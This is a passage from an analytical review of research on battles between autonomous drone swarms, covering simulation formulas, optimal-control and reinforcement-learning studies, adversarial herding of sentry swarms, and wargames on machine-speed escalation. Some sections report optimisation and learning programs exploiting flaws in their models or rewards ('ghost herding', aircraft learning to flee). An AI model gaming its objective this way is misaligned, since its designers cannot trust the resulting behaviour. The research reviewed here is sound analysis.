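Each weapon has a rate of fire, λ, and a range, *R*. Its hit rate falls gradually with distance, from the full rate at point-blank distance to 32 per cent of that rate at *R* and less than 5 per cent at 2*R*.

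In one sample battle, 40 red drones fought 40 blue drones with identical weapons. The red drones spread out and flew around the blue ones, which chased them from behind, and red destroyed every blue drone and the base. Clark and colleagues attribute red's win to the difference in avoidance rules. Although they had both sides' programs, red's advantage was not obvious to them until they watched the battle.

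One battle can't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. Losses are random, so either of two equal swarms could win a given battle. The two sides also had different destinations. Blue flies towards the average position of the red drones, which may be empty air once red drones are passing on both sides of blue. A rerun with red's avoidance switched off would help separate the effect of avoidance from the effect of the different destinations.

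### A formula for the average battle

The main experiment varied the number of drones on each side, their rates of fire and their ranges. That made 5,040 combinations, and the program fought each one five times from different starting positions. Whatever the weapons, the share of red drones alive at the end fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as blue's numbers grew. The curves all had much the same shape and differed mainly in how many blue drones it took to bring the share down. Clark and colleagues call that number the effective number of attackers:

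*N*_eff = *A* × *N*_a × (λ_a/λ_d)^0.6

Here *N*_a is the real number of attackers, and λ_a and λ_d are the attackers' and defenders' rates of fire. The factor *A* depends on the ranges. If the defenders' range *R*_d is more than about 0.6 times the attackers' range *R*_a, then

*A* ≈ 5 × e^(−1.8 *R*_d/*R*_a)

With equal weapons, *A* is 0.83, so 50 attackers have an effective number of 41. Doubling the number of attackers doubles the effective number, but doubling their rate of fire raises it by only half. Longer range can make up for a lower rate of fire. In one comparison, attackers with 1.5 times the range and half the rate of fire did about as well as they had with their original weapons.

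When both sides shot twice as fast, the results hardly changed, which suggests that only the ratio of their rates of fire matters. The study supports this only for a twofold change, because it didn't vary the rates further while keeping their ratio the same. Doubling both rates in a real battle would leave people less time to step in, so an engagement can be too fast to interrupt and still have a predictable average outcome.

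The exponent of 0.6 is less surprising than the rest of the formula, because it is close to the 0.5 given by Lanchester's square law, which *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* applies to direct fire. The exponent would be 1 if the battle broke up into separate duels. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces the number of defenders needed by 29 per cent under the square law and by 34 per cent in the simulation. The gap may arise because some drones have no enemy within range for part of the battle, whereas units in Lanchester's model can always shoot. It may also be an error in the fit, since Clark and colleagues give no margin of error for the exponent.

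### Choosing between two defending drones

The paper's example of how a planner might use the formula has 50 attackers with a rate of fire of 1 and a range of 6. The planner can buy either of two types of defending drone. As a rule of thumb, the defending blue swarm needs twice the effective number of attackers to win.

| | Fast-firing drone | Long-range drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of fire | 2 | 1 |
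| Range | 4 | 6 |
| Factor *A* | 1.51 | 0.83 |
| Effective number of attackers | 49.7 | 41.3 |
| Defenders needed | about 99 | about 83 |

The fast-firing drone is therefore the better buy only if it costs at least 17 per cent less than the other. It is also a riskier choice, because its range is 0.67 times the attackers' range, close to the ratio of about 0.6 at which the formula stops working.

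The rule of thumb doesn't agree with the curve that Clark and colleagues fitted to their results. If the logarithm in their equation is a natural one, the curve simplifies to

share of attackers surviving = 1 / (1 + (*N*_d/*N*_eff)²)

where *N*_d is the number of defenders. With twice the effective number, the share is 1/5, so on average 10 of the 50 attackers would still be alive. Yet the paper counts the defence as a failure if even one attacker gets through. On this curve, the average doesn't fall to one survivor in 50 until there are seven times as many defenders as effective attackers, or about 290 of the long-range drones.

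Clark and colleagues say that the exact form of the curve isn't important, so the attackers may have been eliminated sooner in the simulated battles than the curve suggests. The rule of thumb may come from those battles. A planner would have to check them to find out whether 83 drones are enough.

### Why short-range weapons fail

If the defenders' range is too short, the effective number of attackers jumps at least tenfold and perhaps as much as a thousandfold. This happens at about the same defending range whatever the attackers' range is, so the ratio of the two ranges no longer describes the battle well.

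Clark and colleagues suspect that red's avoidance rule is responsible, and some arithmetic supports this. When a red drone flies straight at a lone blue one, the push away from blue cancels red's thrust at a distance of 2 units. At that distance, a blue weapon with a range of 2 hits at 32 per cent of its full rate, while one with a range of 0.5 hits at less than 0.01 per cent. With the shorter range, blue's drones would spend most of the battle near enemies they can hardly hit, and adding more drones would not help much.

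Blue's designers would find this break hard to predict, because it probably depends on the avoidance distance set in red's software. If red's programmers doubled that distance from 6 units to 12, the forces would balance at 3 units instead of 2. A blue weapon with a range of 1 would score hits only about one-seventeenth as often at 3 units as at 2. Blue could therefore pass every test against the old setting and still fail against the new one. The study kept the avoidance distance at 6 throughout, so it doesn't show how far the break would move.

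### What the averages leave out

Five battles per combination are enough to find the curve but too few to show how much the result of a commander's single battle may differ from the average. If all the attackers survived in half the battles and none survived in the rest, an average of five battles would typically miss the true survival rate of 50% by about 22 percentage points. Measuring the spread of results would show whether this happens, but Clark and colleagues leave that to future work.

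A single run can also be unpredictable for reasons other than chance. In *Critical transition for colliding swarms*, Hindes, Edwards and colleagues (2021) simulated two unarmed swarms that fly into each other, with no randomness during the collision. Each drone attracts and repels all the others by the same rule, whichever swarm they belong to. The swarms scatter after the collision if these forces are weak, but usually merge into one group that circles a fixed centre if the forces are strong enough. Hindes and colleagues could calculate approximately how strong the forces must be for a merger to be possible. But the outcome also depends on how far off-centre the swarms meet, so they generally had to run the simulation to find out whether a particular collision would end in a merger.

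In *The Chaotic Milling Behaviors of Interacting Swarms After Collision*, Kamimoto, Hindes and Schwartz (2023) studied the merged group that forms when two swarms collide. Each drone repeated a regular path when the repulsion between drones was weak, but the motion became chaotic when it was stronger. Describing almost all of the motion took four basic patterns at a repulsion strength of 0.51 and about 140 at 0.89.

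Here the two swarms do become one system. Each drone's position is hard to predict, even for someone who knows all the rules, but the group as a whole still circles a fixed centre. These drones are also attracted to the other swarm's drones as strongly as to their own, whereas the attackers in the simulated battle avoid the defenders. If armed drones did mix in this way, chaos would affect which of them came within range of each other, and in an even fight that might decide the winner.

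### Targets that do not respond

Clark and colleagues based another scenario on the 2017 Service Academies Swarm Challenge. In the simulation, the swarm divides up its targets and each aircraft steers for the point where it expects to meet its own target, an approach similar to the most effective one in the contest. The simulation assumes perfect communication among the defenders, which the overloaded network at Camp Roberts could not have provided.

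In the simulation, each attacker flies at a random speed in a random direction within 45 degrees of the course to the base. Its speed and direction stay fixed, and it is destroyed as soon as a defender comes within range. The defenders always win eventually, so the only outcome that varies is how long they take.

Up to a certain number of attackers, each extra one adds relatively little to the total time. Beyond that threshold, the time grows in proportion to the number of attackers. The threshold rises with the number of defenders to the power of 1.5, so twice as many defenders can handle 2.8 times as many attackers before reaching it. Averages over ten runs typically differ from a smooth curve by 14 per cent, and the best possible alignment of the data would have reduced this only to 12 per cent.

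The formula fits well but may not explain much. In it, increasing the time defenders take to reach top speed from 5 to 10 time units raises the break point by 28 per cent, which would make slow acceleration an advantage. Clark and colleagues don't discuss this.

These attackers don't respond to the defenders, so the scenario fails the first test for a swarm-versus-swarm engagement. Their fixed courses also make planning much easier. In one example, an optimisation program planned the defenders' routes in advance and needed only five of the ten available defenders. If the attackers dodged, such a plan would soon be out of date.

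### Planning the defenders' flight paths

Clark and Kaminer had already studied planned defence against attackers that do respond. In *Modeling and Control of Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements* and its February 2026 successor, *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, a computer plans the defenders' flight paths before the battle to give the base the best chance of survival. The attackers steer around the defenders, but the defenders keep to their planned paths, so only one side reacts during the fight.

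Random losses are difficult to include in this kind of planning, so the studies give each drone a probability of being alive, which falls gradually when enemies are near. In the simplest version of the model, this probability does not affect how the drones move, so a defender that is almost certainly dead still repels attackers at full strength. The optimisation program exploited this error by using such defenders as a barrier, which the 2026 paper calls "ghost herding".

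Two versions correct the error. One reduces each drone's push in proportion to its probability of being alive, and the other removes a drone once that probability falls to 50 per cent. The 2026 paper compares how many defenders each version requires to protect the base from 50 attackers.

| How losses affect movement | Attackers have 10% longer range | Defenders have 10% longer range |
|---|---|---|
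| No effect | 21 | 21 |
| Push shrinks with the chance of being alive | 52 | 37 |
| Drone removed at 50% | 65 | 30 |

This is good evidence that a designer has to model the two swarms together, including how losses on one side change the other side's movements. Without that feedback, a force of 21 looked sufficient when the corrected versions required at least 30, and better weapons appeared to have no effect. The average was still predictable with the feedback included, since both corrected versions agreed fairly well with the average of 200 runs with random losses, even in a battle between 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders.

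The corrected versions still give different numbers for how many defenders are enough, and neither version's number is consistently higher. The change in range reduces the number of defenders needed by 29 per cent in one version and by 54 per cent in the other. The formula from Clark and colleagues also gives 29 per cent for the same change, though that may be a coincidence, since their defenders chase the attackers instead of flying planned paths.

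The 2026 paper also provides some evidence about single battles. It reports 200 simulations, with random losses, of each of four defence plans. The corrected versions predicted that the base would fall under two of the plans, which had too few defenders, and survive under the other two. The base's average survival agreed well with these predictions. The base either survives a run or doesn't, so an average near 0 or 1 means that almost every run ended the same way. The winner of a single battle was therefore probably predictable in these four cases, even though it was impossible to predict which drones would be lost. The plans came from either side of the point where the defence starts to succeed, so they provide much less evidence about battles close to that point.

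None of this work checks the models against real flights. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* warns against treating its defender counts as requirements for a real engagement. Flights could test the movement rules, but the paper notes that they would be less useful for testing the losses. If software chose at random which aircraft to count as destroyed, the experiment would only repeat the model's assumption about losses.

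### Wrong guesses about the attackers

Both optimal-control papers assume that the defenders know the attackers' tactics and weapons or can estimate them. *Defense Against Adversarial Swarms with Parameter Uncertainty* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the estimate is slightly wrong. In its simulation, 10 defenders with a far higher rate of fire protect a base from 100 attackers. A plan optimised for the assumed values could fail catastrophically if one of them was a little off. For example, the defenders had more trouble herding the attackers away if the attackers let them get closer than expected before avoiding them. The plan was also sensitive to errors in the attackers' assumed weapon range, but errors in their assumed rate of fire made little difference.

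Walton and colleagues then optimised the plan for a range of possible values instead of a single guess. The new plan worked well across the range for most of the values that had caused trouble, and the researchers suggest that defenders may not need precise knowledge of the attackers. They also tested a second set of flocking rules, and planning for a range helped there too.

In each case, however, the planning program had the attackers' equations, and only one number was uncertain at a time. Real defenders would be unsure of many numbers at once, and the enemy might use different equations. The enemy might also change its rules after seeing how the defenders fly, and planning for a fixed range of values doesn't allow for that.

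## Simulations in which one swarm learns from or exploits the other

A designer who can't foresee an opponent's tactics can use reinforcement learning to look for a response. A program tries out actions in a simulator, receives a score, and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. Unlike the planning programs in the previous section, it doesn't need the opponent's equations, but somebody has to supply an opponent for it to practise against.

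### Practice against fixed attacks

Demir and Ure, in *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation*, trained a program to command a defending swarm. Once a second, the program divides the swarm into up to five groups and sets an average change in speed and turning rate for each group, along with how far the drones may vary from that average. Each drone then draws its own command at random. The program's input describes both swarms only as a few clusters, each with a position and a spread, so it stays the same size however many drones there are.

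In one simulated battle, 100 defenders bunched in a small area faced 50 attackers spread over a wider front. The defenders spread out on the way and then split into three groups. In a second battle, 50 attackers came in two waves against 50 defenders, and two fast groups of defenders went for the second wave while a third dealt with the first. When Demir and Ure added a reward for outnumbering the enemy locally, the program kept the defenders together in the same two-wave battle, and they destroyed the first wave before going on to the second. The defenders eliminated every attacker in all three battles, but the paper gives no win rate and doesn't compare the program with any other method.

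Demir and Ure's program practised for 800,000 steps against the same kinds of attack that it faced in the demonstrations. They say that it works without knowledge of the enemy's strategy, but this is true only in the sense that nobody gave it the attackers' rules. They acknowledge that it still needs testing against an enemy that acts intelligently, and suggest making two learning programs compete.

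### A swarm that learned to switch tactics

*Coordinating Team Tactics for Swarm-vs.-Swarm Adversarial Games* (Strickland, 2022) went further by testing learned software against a tactic that was not used in its training. Strickland worked with several of the Georgia Tech researchers behind the 2017 contests and began with one of their tactics, Greedy Shooter, in which each aircraft chases the nearest enemy. The alternative, Double Attack, is a tactic from human fighter pilots in which one aircraft lures an enemy into a predictable position and its partner shoots.

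Double Attack worked well against isolated enemies but poorly against groups, where another enemy often shot one of the pair before they had finished the manoeuvre. Even in two-against-two battles, much depended on where the aircraft started. The pair could attack the two Greedy Shooters one at a time if they were far apart, but if they were close together, the second could often shoot while the pair was attacking the first.

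Strickland therefore trained a controller to switch between the two tactics. Each aircraft chooses whether to chase the nearest enemy, pair up with a particular teammate for a Double Attack, or set its own rate of turn. It makes this choice ten times a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each one. The controller learned from 1,000 practice battles, each at most 50 seconds long, against opponents that used one of the two tactics throughout.

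The score for each test is the average of two shares, the team's own aircraft that survive and the enemy aircraft that it destroys. An even fight therefore scores 0.5. These are the results for controllers that practised in battles of two against two:

| Opponent in the test | Controller | 2 a side | 16 a side | 64 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Shooter | Untrained | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
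| | Trained against Greedy Shooter | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| | Trained against Double Attack | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Double Attack | Untrained | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| | Trained against Double Attack | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| | Trained against Greedy Shooter | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Although a score is not a win rate, in the smallest battles it can be used to calculate the minimum share in which the trained team destroyed every opponent. When the controller trained against Greedy Shooter faced that tactic with two aircraft on each side, an average of 19 per cent of the opposing aircraft survived. In any battle with a surviving opponent, at least half the opposing aircraft survived, so such battles can have made up at most 38 per cent of the total. The trained team therefore destroyed both opponents in at least 62 per cent of battles, though it may have lost both its own aircraft in some of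 them.

The controllers did about as well against a tactic they had not trained against as against the one they had. They also coped with battles 32 times larger than any in their training. But the unfamiliar tactic was not entirely new, because Greedy Shooter and Double Attack are both built into the controller as options, so each trained team could use its opponent's tactic itself. A real enemy might use a tactic that the controller does not include.

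Training also accounts for only part of the advantage. The untrained controller switched tactics more or less at random and still scored 0.65 against Greedy Shooter at 16 a side. It therefore already had about two-thirds of the trained controller's margin over an even fight.

Strickland thinks that switching spreads a team's aim across the enemy swarm, while Greedy Shooters concentrate on the closest opponents. The aircraft reconsider so often that they almost never complete a Double Attack. They seem to benefit from its opening moments, when two aircraft line up side by side, though that is not the manoeuvre's purpose. The designer could measure the average result, but this explanation for it is still a hypothesis.

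In an earlier version, when the reward gave equal weight to surviving and to destroying enemies, the aircraft unexpectedly learned mostly to run away. Strickland solved this by rewarding survival only if every enemy was destroyed. Both surprises came from one side's software, against an opponent that never changed.

The training method also leaves some randomness in the final controller's choices, and Strickland points out that opponents would probably exploit a completely consistent program. So even someone with both sides' software couldn't predict exactly how the next battle would go, although average results vary little from one trained controller to another.

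### When both sides learn

Since then, researchers have moved towards training against many opponents. The basic method is self-play, which produced very strong programs for Go and for video games such as StarCraft II. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play between two sides, in which one side's software stays frozen while the other's adapts to it, and then they swap.

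The same paper points out a well-known weakness, which is that a program can become too specialised in beating its current opponent and lose the ability to beat earlier ones. Like the rock-paper-scissors players described earlier, two programs that always adapt to each other's latest version may never settle on a strategy. A remedy called fictitious self-play trains each side against the whole range of its opponent's past strategies. Many of those are too weak or too strong for it to learn much from, so a refinement picks the more challenging ones more often.

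Even a large collection of past versions may be too uniform, because they all descend from one program. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by adding separately trained opponents. The program in training races against its own earlier versions 75 per cent of the time, and otherwise against a fixed league of these opponents. Some of them take big risks, and others have learned different racing lines. Racing is a simpler contest than a swarm battle, but a swarm trained only against copies of itself also lacks experience against different kinds of opponents.

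*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026), which develops a method for evolving two opposing sides, notes that self-play looks for the most robust solution, not every possible way to beat a given opponent. A swarm designer needs both a robust solution to put in the drones and a list of the ways an opponent could beat it.

It is hard to tell whether two learning sides are making progress, because if both improve equally, each still wins half the time. Strickland suggests occasionally testing a learner against a fixed tactic, but warns that better results in that test may not carry over to an unknown enemy.

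A better way to test whether a designer can predict results against an unknown opponent is to freeze his finished swarm and have new programs search only for ways to beat it. Half of every self-play round already works this way. If one of the new programs soon wins easily, his forecast held only for the old opponents, which would be direct evidence that he cannot predict the outcome without the enemy's software. If many well-funded attempts fail, the forecast deserves more trust, although an enemy could still do something that the simulator doesn't allow. Neither Strickland nor Demir and Ure ran this test, so their successes are weak evidence about an enemy who is free to adapt.

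### Steering a swarm through its own rules

An enemy who knows how a swarm reacts can use those reactions to steer it. The attackers in Clark and colleagues' simulated battles avoid defenders, so a defender that stays on their left pushes them to the right, much as a dog moves sheep. Defenders can use this tactic, called herding, to protect a base without firing.

Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020), in *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, used a similar weakness to break open a ring of sentries. The sentries ran a program called SHARKS, which the same researchers had published two years earlier. Each sentry follows two rules:

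1. Stay at a set distance from the target in the middle.
2. Move away from the nearest neighbour, at an angle that keeps the ring turning.

The sentries don't exchange messages, so they can't check whether a neighbour belongs to the swarm. The intruders run a near copy of SHARKS, but they move away only from each other, at a fifth of the usual pace, and ignore the sentries. A sentry moves away from a nearby intruder as it would from another sentry. As the intruders slowly spread out, they push the sentries together on one part of the circle and open a gap elsewhere.

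Wolf and colleagues ran 9,072 simulations. With two intruders and eight sentries, the largest gap averaged 23.5 per cent of the circle. With 64 sentries, the gap averaged 6.5 per cent for two intruders and 7.8 per cent for eight intruders.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that the attack works better against small swarms, where it opens a wider gap in absolute terms. Relative to normal spacing, however, it had more effect on the large swarm. Eight evenly spaced sentries are 12.5 per cent of the circle apart, while 64 are 1.6 per cent apart. Two intruders made the gap about twice as wide as normal in the small swarm and about four times as wide in the large one. The absolute width matters if the target is safe only while gaps stay below a certain size, but the relative width is more useful for judging whether having many sentries is enough to keep the ring intact.

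At one of the four settings that the team tried for the two rules, sentries moved twice as far away from neighbours as they did towards their proper distance from the target, and the intruders never opened a gap. At the other three settings, the gap averaged between 16 and 19 per cent. Designers who knew about this attack could therefore stop it with a small change to the program, though a different attack might exploit the new setting.

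This is good evidence that a swarm can pass its designers' tests and still fail against an opponent they had not considered, but it does little to show that two swarms become one unpredictable system. The intruders ignore the sentries, so only one side responds to the other, and the plan succeeds because the sentries' response is easy to predict. The simulation also has no weapons, doesn't track collisions, and keeps the target still.

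An enemy could exploit learned software in other ways. Strickland's controller can't distinguish a decoy from an armed aircraft, so cheap decoys could divert it from the real threat. If a swarm kept learning during real engagements, an enemy could also keep changing his behaviour to spoil what it learned. Strickland proposes that the swarm carry a backup of an earlier version that worked well and return to it when results get worse. A clever enemy might then try to trigger the return on purpose, but the swarm would at least be running a version whose average performance its designers had measured.

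### Recognising the opponent's tactics

If a swarm could identify its opponent's tactics early enough, its designers would not need to know those tactics in advance. Peltier and colleagues trained neural networks to identify tactics from the movements of simulated attackers. Strickland describes a 2018 method by Hoang and colleagues in which software first learns a separate counter to each of several known enemy policies. It then learns to detect when the enemy has switched policies, and switches its own counter to match.

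Recognition helps only against tactics the program has been trained to identify. A program trained on four tactics will usually classify a fifth as whichever of the four it most resembles, possibly with high confidence, and the swarm may then use the wrong counter. Adding an "unknown" category is safer but doesn't provide a response to the new tactic. An enemy can also feint by flying one tactic until the other swarm responds, then switching to another.

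Within those limits, recognition makes a fight more predictable if only one side has it. If both sides have it, each side's response gives the other a reason to change. Suppose each swarm has two formations, spread and bunched. Blue has the advantage when the formations match, and red when they differ. Both start spread, so red bunches. Blue recognises this and bunches too, red spreads out again, and blue follows. After four changes, both are back in their original formations, and the cycle repeats as long as both have drones left.

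This adds another loop of reaction, but someone with both programs could still forecast it. If blue needs 5 seconds to recognise and answer a change and red needs 15, a full cycle takes 40 seconds, and blue has the advantage for 30 of them. A designer who has only blue's program doesn't know red's 15 seconds, so can't tell which side will have the advantage for longer. Random choices or recognition errors would make the cycle irregular, so even someone with both programs could forecast only the average.

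The example also shows why recognition may leave people less time to intervene. If red cut its response time from 15 seconds to 5, the two sides would have the advantage equally often, and at 2 seconds red would have it most of the time. Red would lose that advantage if an operator had to confirm each change of formation. An operator has more time to use the same information before the swarms meet.

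## Wargames with autonomous forces on both sides

In a wargame, people play the commanders or governments in an imagined conflict, and their decisions change what happens next. Wargames can therefore help us judge whether a clash between machines would spread, but they are usually much less useful for predicting the clash itself.

### Who decides the result of a clash

Determining the losses when two forces meet in a wargame is called adjudication. An umpire can decide from experience, players can look up the odds in a table and roll dice, or a computer model can calculate the result.

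In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to represent remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and vehicles that use AI to keep track of their surroundings. This is a reasonable way to study how a commander would use such vehicles, but the designers have to decide beforehand how well the vehicles fight.

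Suppose the designers of another game give a blue swarm a 60 per cent chance of stopping a red one. Blue will then stop red in about 60 of 100 games, whoever is playing. If the true chance is 20 per cent because red exploits a flaw in blue's software, as Wolf and colleagues' intruders did with the ring of sentries, the game will not show it. The game can still show whether a commander would risk an attack at the assumed odds, and what he would do if it failed.

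An Atlantic Council article on cyber wargames explains that designers depict only some features of a physical environment such as the sea, and players fill in the rest from experience. This works less well for cyber operations because experts disagree about what the environment consists of. Swarm battles are probably closer to the cyber case, since hardly anyone has seen one.

A computer model that follows every drone on both sides, as Clark and colleagues' simulations do, could produce results that surprise the umpires as well as the players, though these would be only as reliable as the simulation. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) accept that simulations can help with adjudication but warn that automation can create "false precision". They regard wargames as a way to explore human decisions, not to predict outcomes.

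### RAND's game of thinking machines

The closest published test of the escalation argument is a game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Wong and colleagues. The game is set in a future where everyone has AI and autonomous systems, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance the power of China, which dominates East Asia. Yuna Wong says in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

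An article published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the game move by move. China left many battlefield decisions to AI, but most of its forces were crewed. On the US and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and machines did much of the fighting.

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The US responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI system for advising commanders. This had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
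2. The US and Japan held large exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China just watched.
3. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players were baffled and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.
4. China took a harder line and began unrestricted submarine operations. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank as a result.
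5. The US and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft.
6. The US and Japan decided that this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. These were the first deaths.
7. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory.

The game ended there, but the US side said that it would otherwise have considered attacking China's carriers.

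### Was speed the cause?

The sequence of moves only weakly supports RAND's finding that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong likewise says that the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage. But a destroyer takes hours or days to set up a blockade, and the Americans would probably have found this one just as puzzling with another week to think about it. The first move that killed people came after the US and Japan decided that China had gone too far.

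The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article gives two other causes: nobody could tell what the machines were trying to do, and players found it psychologically easy to attack something with nobody aboard. Wong's team watched the whole game and may have seen fast exchanges that a short retelling leaves out. As retold, however, the crisis looks more like Bracken's account of 1914 than the split-second exchange Altmann and Sauer imagine.

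In the game, the loss of unmanned aircraft was enough to provoke an attack on a crewed submarine, although Wong says her team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring or even noticing. She says the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that it was a different game afterwards. Both governments may well have had time to treat the early losses as minor, but the conflict still escalated.

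RAND concludes that escalation is less likely, and miscalculation less harmful, when people make the decisions and most of the forces are machines. The reverse arrangement is the most dangerous, because people can't interrupt the machines' decisions and the resulting losses include human lives, which makes retaliation more likely. In the game, the safer arrangement put the US and Japan at a military disadvantage, because they kept reacting while China chose when to escalate.

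This conclusion is plausible, but one game can't establish it. China differed from its opponents in who made decisions, in how many people were exposed, and in its aims, since the scenario had it trying to impose its will on its neighbours. Any of these differences could explain why it escalated. To separate the first two, RAND would have needed to run at least four games with the same political scenario, one for each combination of human or machine decisions with crewed or unmanned forces, and to repeat them with different players.

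RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends wargaming more scenarios. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article adds that results depend on who plays, so nobody can say with certainty that a real crisis would develop this way.

The game is also only indirect evidence about swarms, because no move in this account is a battle between two swarms. The same article, using a chart from RAND's report, sorts autonomous systems by how fast they have to decide. It puts missile defences in the fast group and "strategic swarms", which use massed drones for effects comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, in the group slow enough for people to stay involved. That seems right for launching such an attack, but we can infer little from it about the last seconds of a fight between two swarms.

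### The Taiwan studies

*Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, relies mostly on a dataset of military drone transfers from 1995 to 2023 and case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, rather than on evidence about battles between swarms, as its title might suggest. This evidence supports its conclusion that drones have changed warfare gradually. Its judgement that China is better placed to use drones over Taiwan rests largely on what each side owns and how far its forces would have to travel.

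The study also included one tabletop exercise, a wargame in which participants mostly discuss and plan, to develop new ways of using drones in such a war. According to CNAS (2024), one finding of the exercise was that geography puts the US at a disadvantage. *How underwater drones could shape a potential Taiwan-China conflict* (O'Donnell, 2024) reports that the exercise also led to the expectation that advanced underwater drones and greater autonomy would shape the conflict. None of these findings concerns how two swarms would react to each other.

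The think tank's next exercise did include swarms. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, set it 42 days into a war over Taiwan, when both sides had used up most of their best long-range missiles. Three teams of players planned the American defence of a Marine unit on the Japanese island of Yonaguni and of air bases on Mindanao in the Philippines. They faced six Chinese attacks:

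| | Yonaguni | Mindanao |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | 18 long-range drones in three waves | 20 jet drones in four waves |
| Second attack | a drone boat carrying smaller attack drones | 35 drones, four cruise missiles and a ballistic missile |
| Third attack | an autonomous swarm of about 220 small drones | 30 autonomous jet drones launched together |

Pettyjohn and Campbell call this a one-sided planning exercise because they scripted the Chinese attacks in advance. The American players had some interceptor drones, but the attackers couldn't react to how the players used them. The exercise therefore fails the first test for a swarm-versus-swarm engagement.

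The wargame was more informative about how geography affects defence. Yonaguni covers less than 11 square miles, so defenders in different places could protect each other, and they had ample weapons for the first two attacks. Mindanao's bases are about 100 miles apart, so each needed its own short-range defences, and there were not enough for all of them. The players also found uses for mobile launchers, which could fire and move before the enemy shot back.

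Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that American forces would probably struggle against large swarms without new technology, because weapons that engage drones one at a time become saturated. Arithmetic supports this. A gun that has a range of three kilometres and needs five seconds per drone can destroy 20 drones before the rest arrive, if they fly at 30 metres a second. Stopping 220 that arrive together would take 11 such guns. A designer could predict this result without running a game, because it doesn't depend on any complicated interaction between the two sides.

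They propose a defence that combines high-power microwaves, which can disable many small drones at once at short range, with AI that chooses which weapon to fire at which target. More automation makes sense for a unit facing 220 drones, but this competitive pressure to automate is what worries Altmann and Sauer. The exercise could show the benefits of a faster defence but not the risk of starting an unwanted war, because the war was already six weeks old and a scripted opponent can't misread a defensive move.

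### Later games

The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) examined how underwater drones might affect a war over Taiwan, using players on both sides and a control team that decided the results. Long-range underwater drones are slow, but limited communications make it hard to give them new orders quickly, so people can lose the chance to intervene even when nothing happens at machine speed.

Other recent drone games have dealt with bases, not with battles between swarms. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Defending U.S. Military Bases Against Drones?* describes a RAND exercise in March 2025, the sixth in a series, with more than 100 participants. Its scenarios set drone incursions at Fort Bliss in Texas and Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. According to Air Force Times' *These wargames explored drone attacks on US military bases*, many details are classified, but a main finding is that the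 military can't protect domestic bases without help from local and state authorities. Working out who may do what is slow.

"Wargame" can also mean a computer simulation. RUSI's *The Humble Brag* discusses a Chinese simulation, reported in January 2025, in which American anti-ship missiles sank a Chinese destroyer. This fight raises some of the same questions about saturated defences as a swarm-versus-swarm engagement, but only one side resembles a swarm.

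### How people reacted

RAND's players had trouble managing what the machines did, but a wargame's design can cause that trouble. If each turn represents several hours, the umpires can only tell players about a ten-second exchange after it has finished. The rules then prevent players from interrupting, even if they could have reacted fast enough in a real engagement. A better test would run the exchange in real time, give players a recall button, and count how often they pressed it early enough to make a difference.

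The evidence that players misread machines is stronger, since the American side plainly didn't understand the blockade by one ship. But people also misread each other in an amphibious warfare simulation that the Department of Defense appears to have run in 2014, with no autonomous weapons in the relevant moves. In the game, China moved some nuclear missiles out of their garrisons to keep them safe. The US took this as a deliberate show of resolve and sent its own missile submarines to sea. China later deployed submarines as a real signal, but the US didn't receive the intelligence. RAND's game therefore can't show that machines make misreading more common without a comparison game in which people run the blockade.

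CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* finds that gaps in knowledge about an adversary's algorithms raise the risk of escalation, but only once fighting has begun. The RAND game loosely fits this finding, because China did nothing when its opponents put their missile defences on full autonomy before the shooting started.

Caution in an AI, as well as aggression, may push a crisis towards war. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI playing the US National Security Council in a crisis game with a council of people. The people gave up the small islands of Kinmen and Matsu as indefensible, but they sent escorts through a Chinese blockade and told China they considered its attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down. The AI was more cautious, and China invaded Taiwan. The AI was making policy rather than flying drones, and one crisis with each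 council is too little to show that caution caused the invasion. Even so, a rule that makes software hold back may not be safe in every crisis.

RAND reports that players in its game adjusted their machines' autonomy to signal resolve and commitment, which is nearly the opposite of adding a pause. The signal works only if the other side can tell how much autonomy the machines have, and a ship with autonomous missile defences looks much like one without them. The Belfer Center at Harvard, in an analysis not based on a game, expects real leaders to be more careful. It predicts that American policymakers would limit autonomous weapons during a blockade of Taiwan to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines, because of the risk of escalation.

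### What a few games can support

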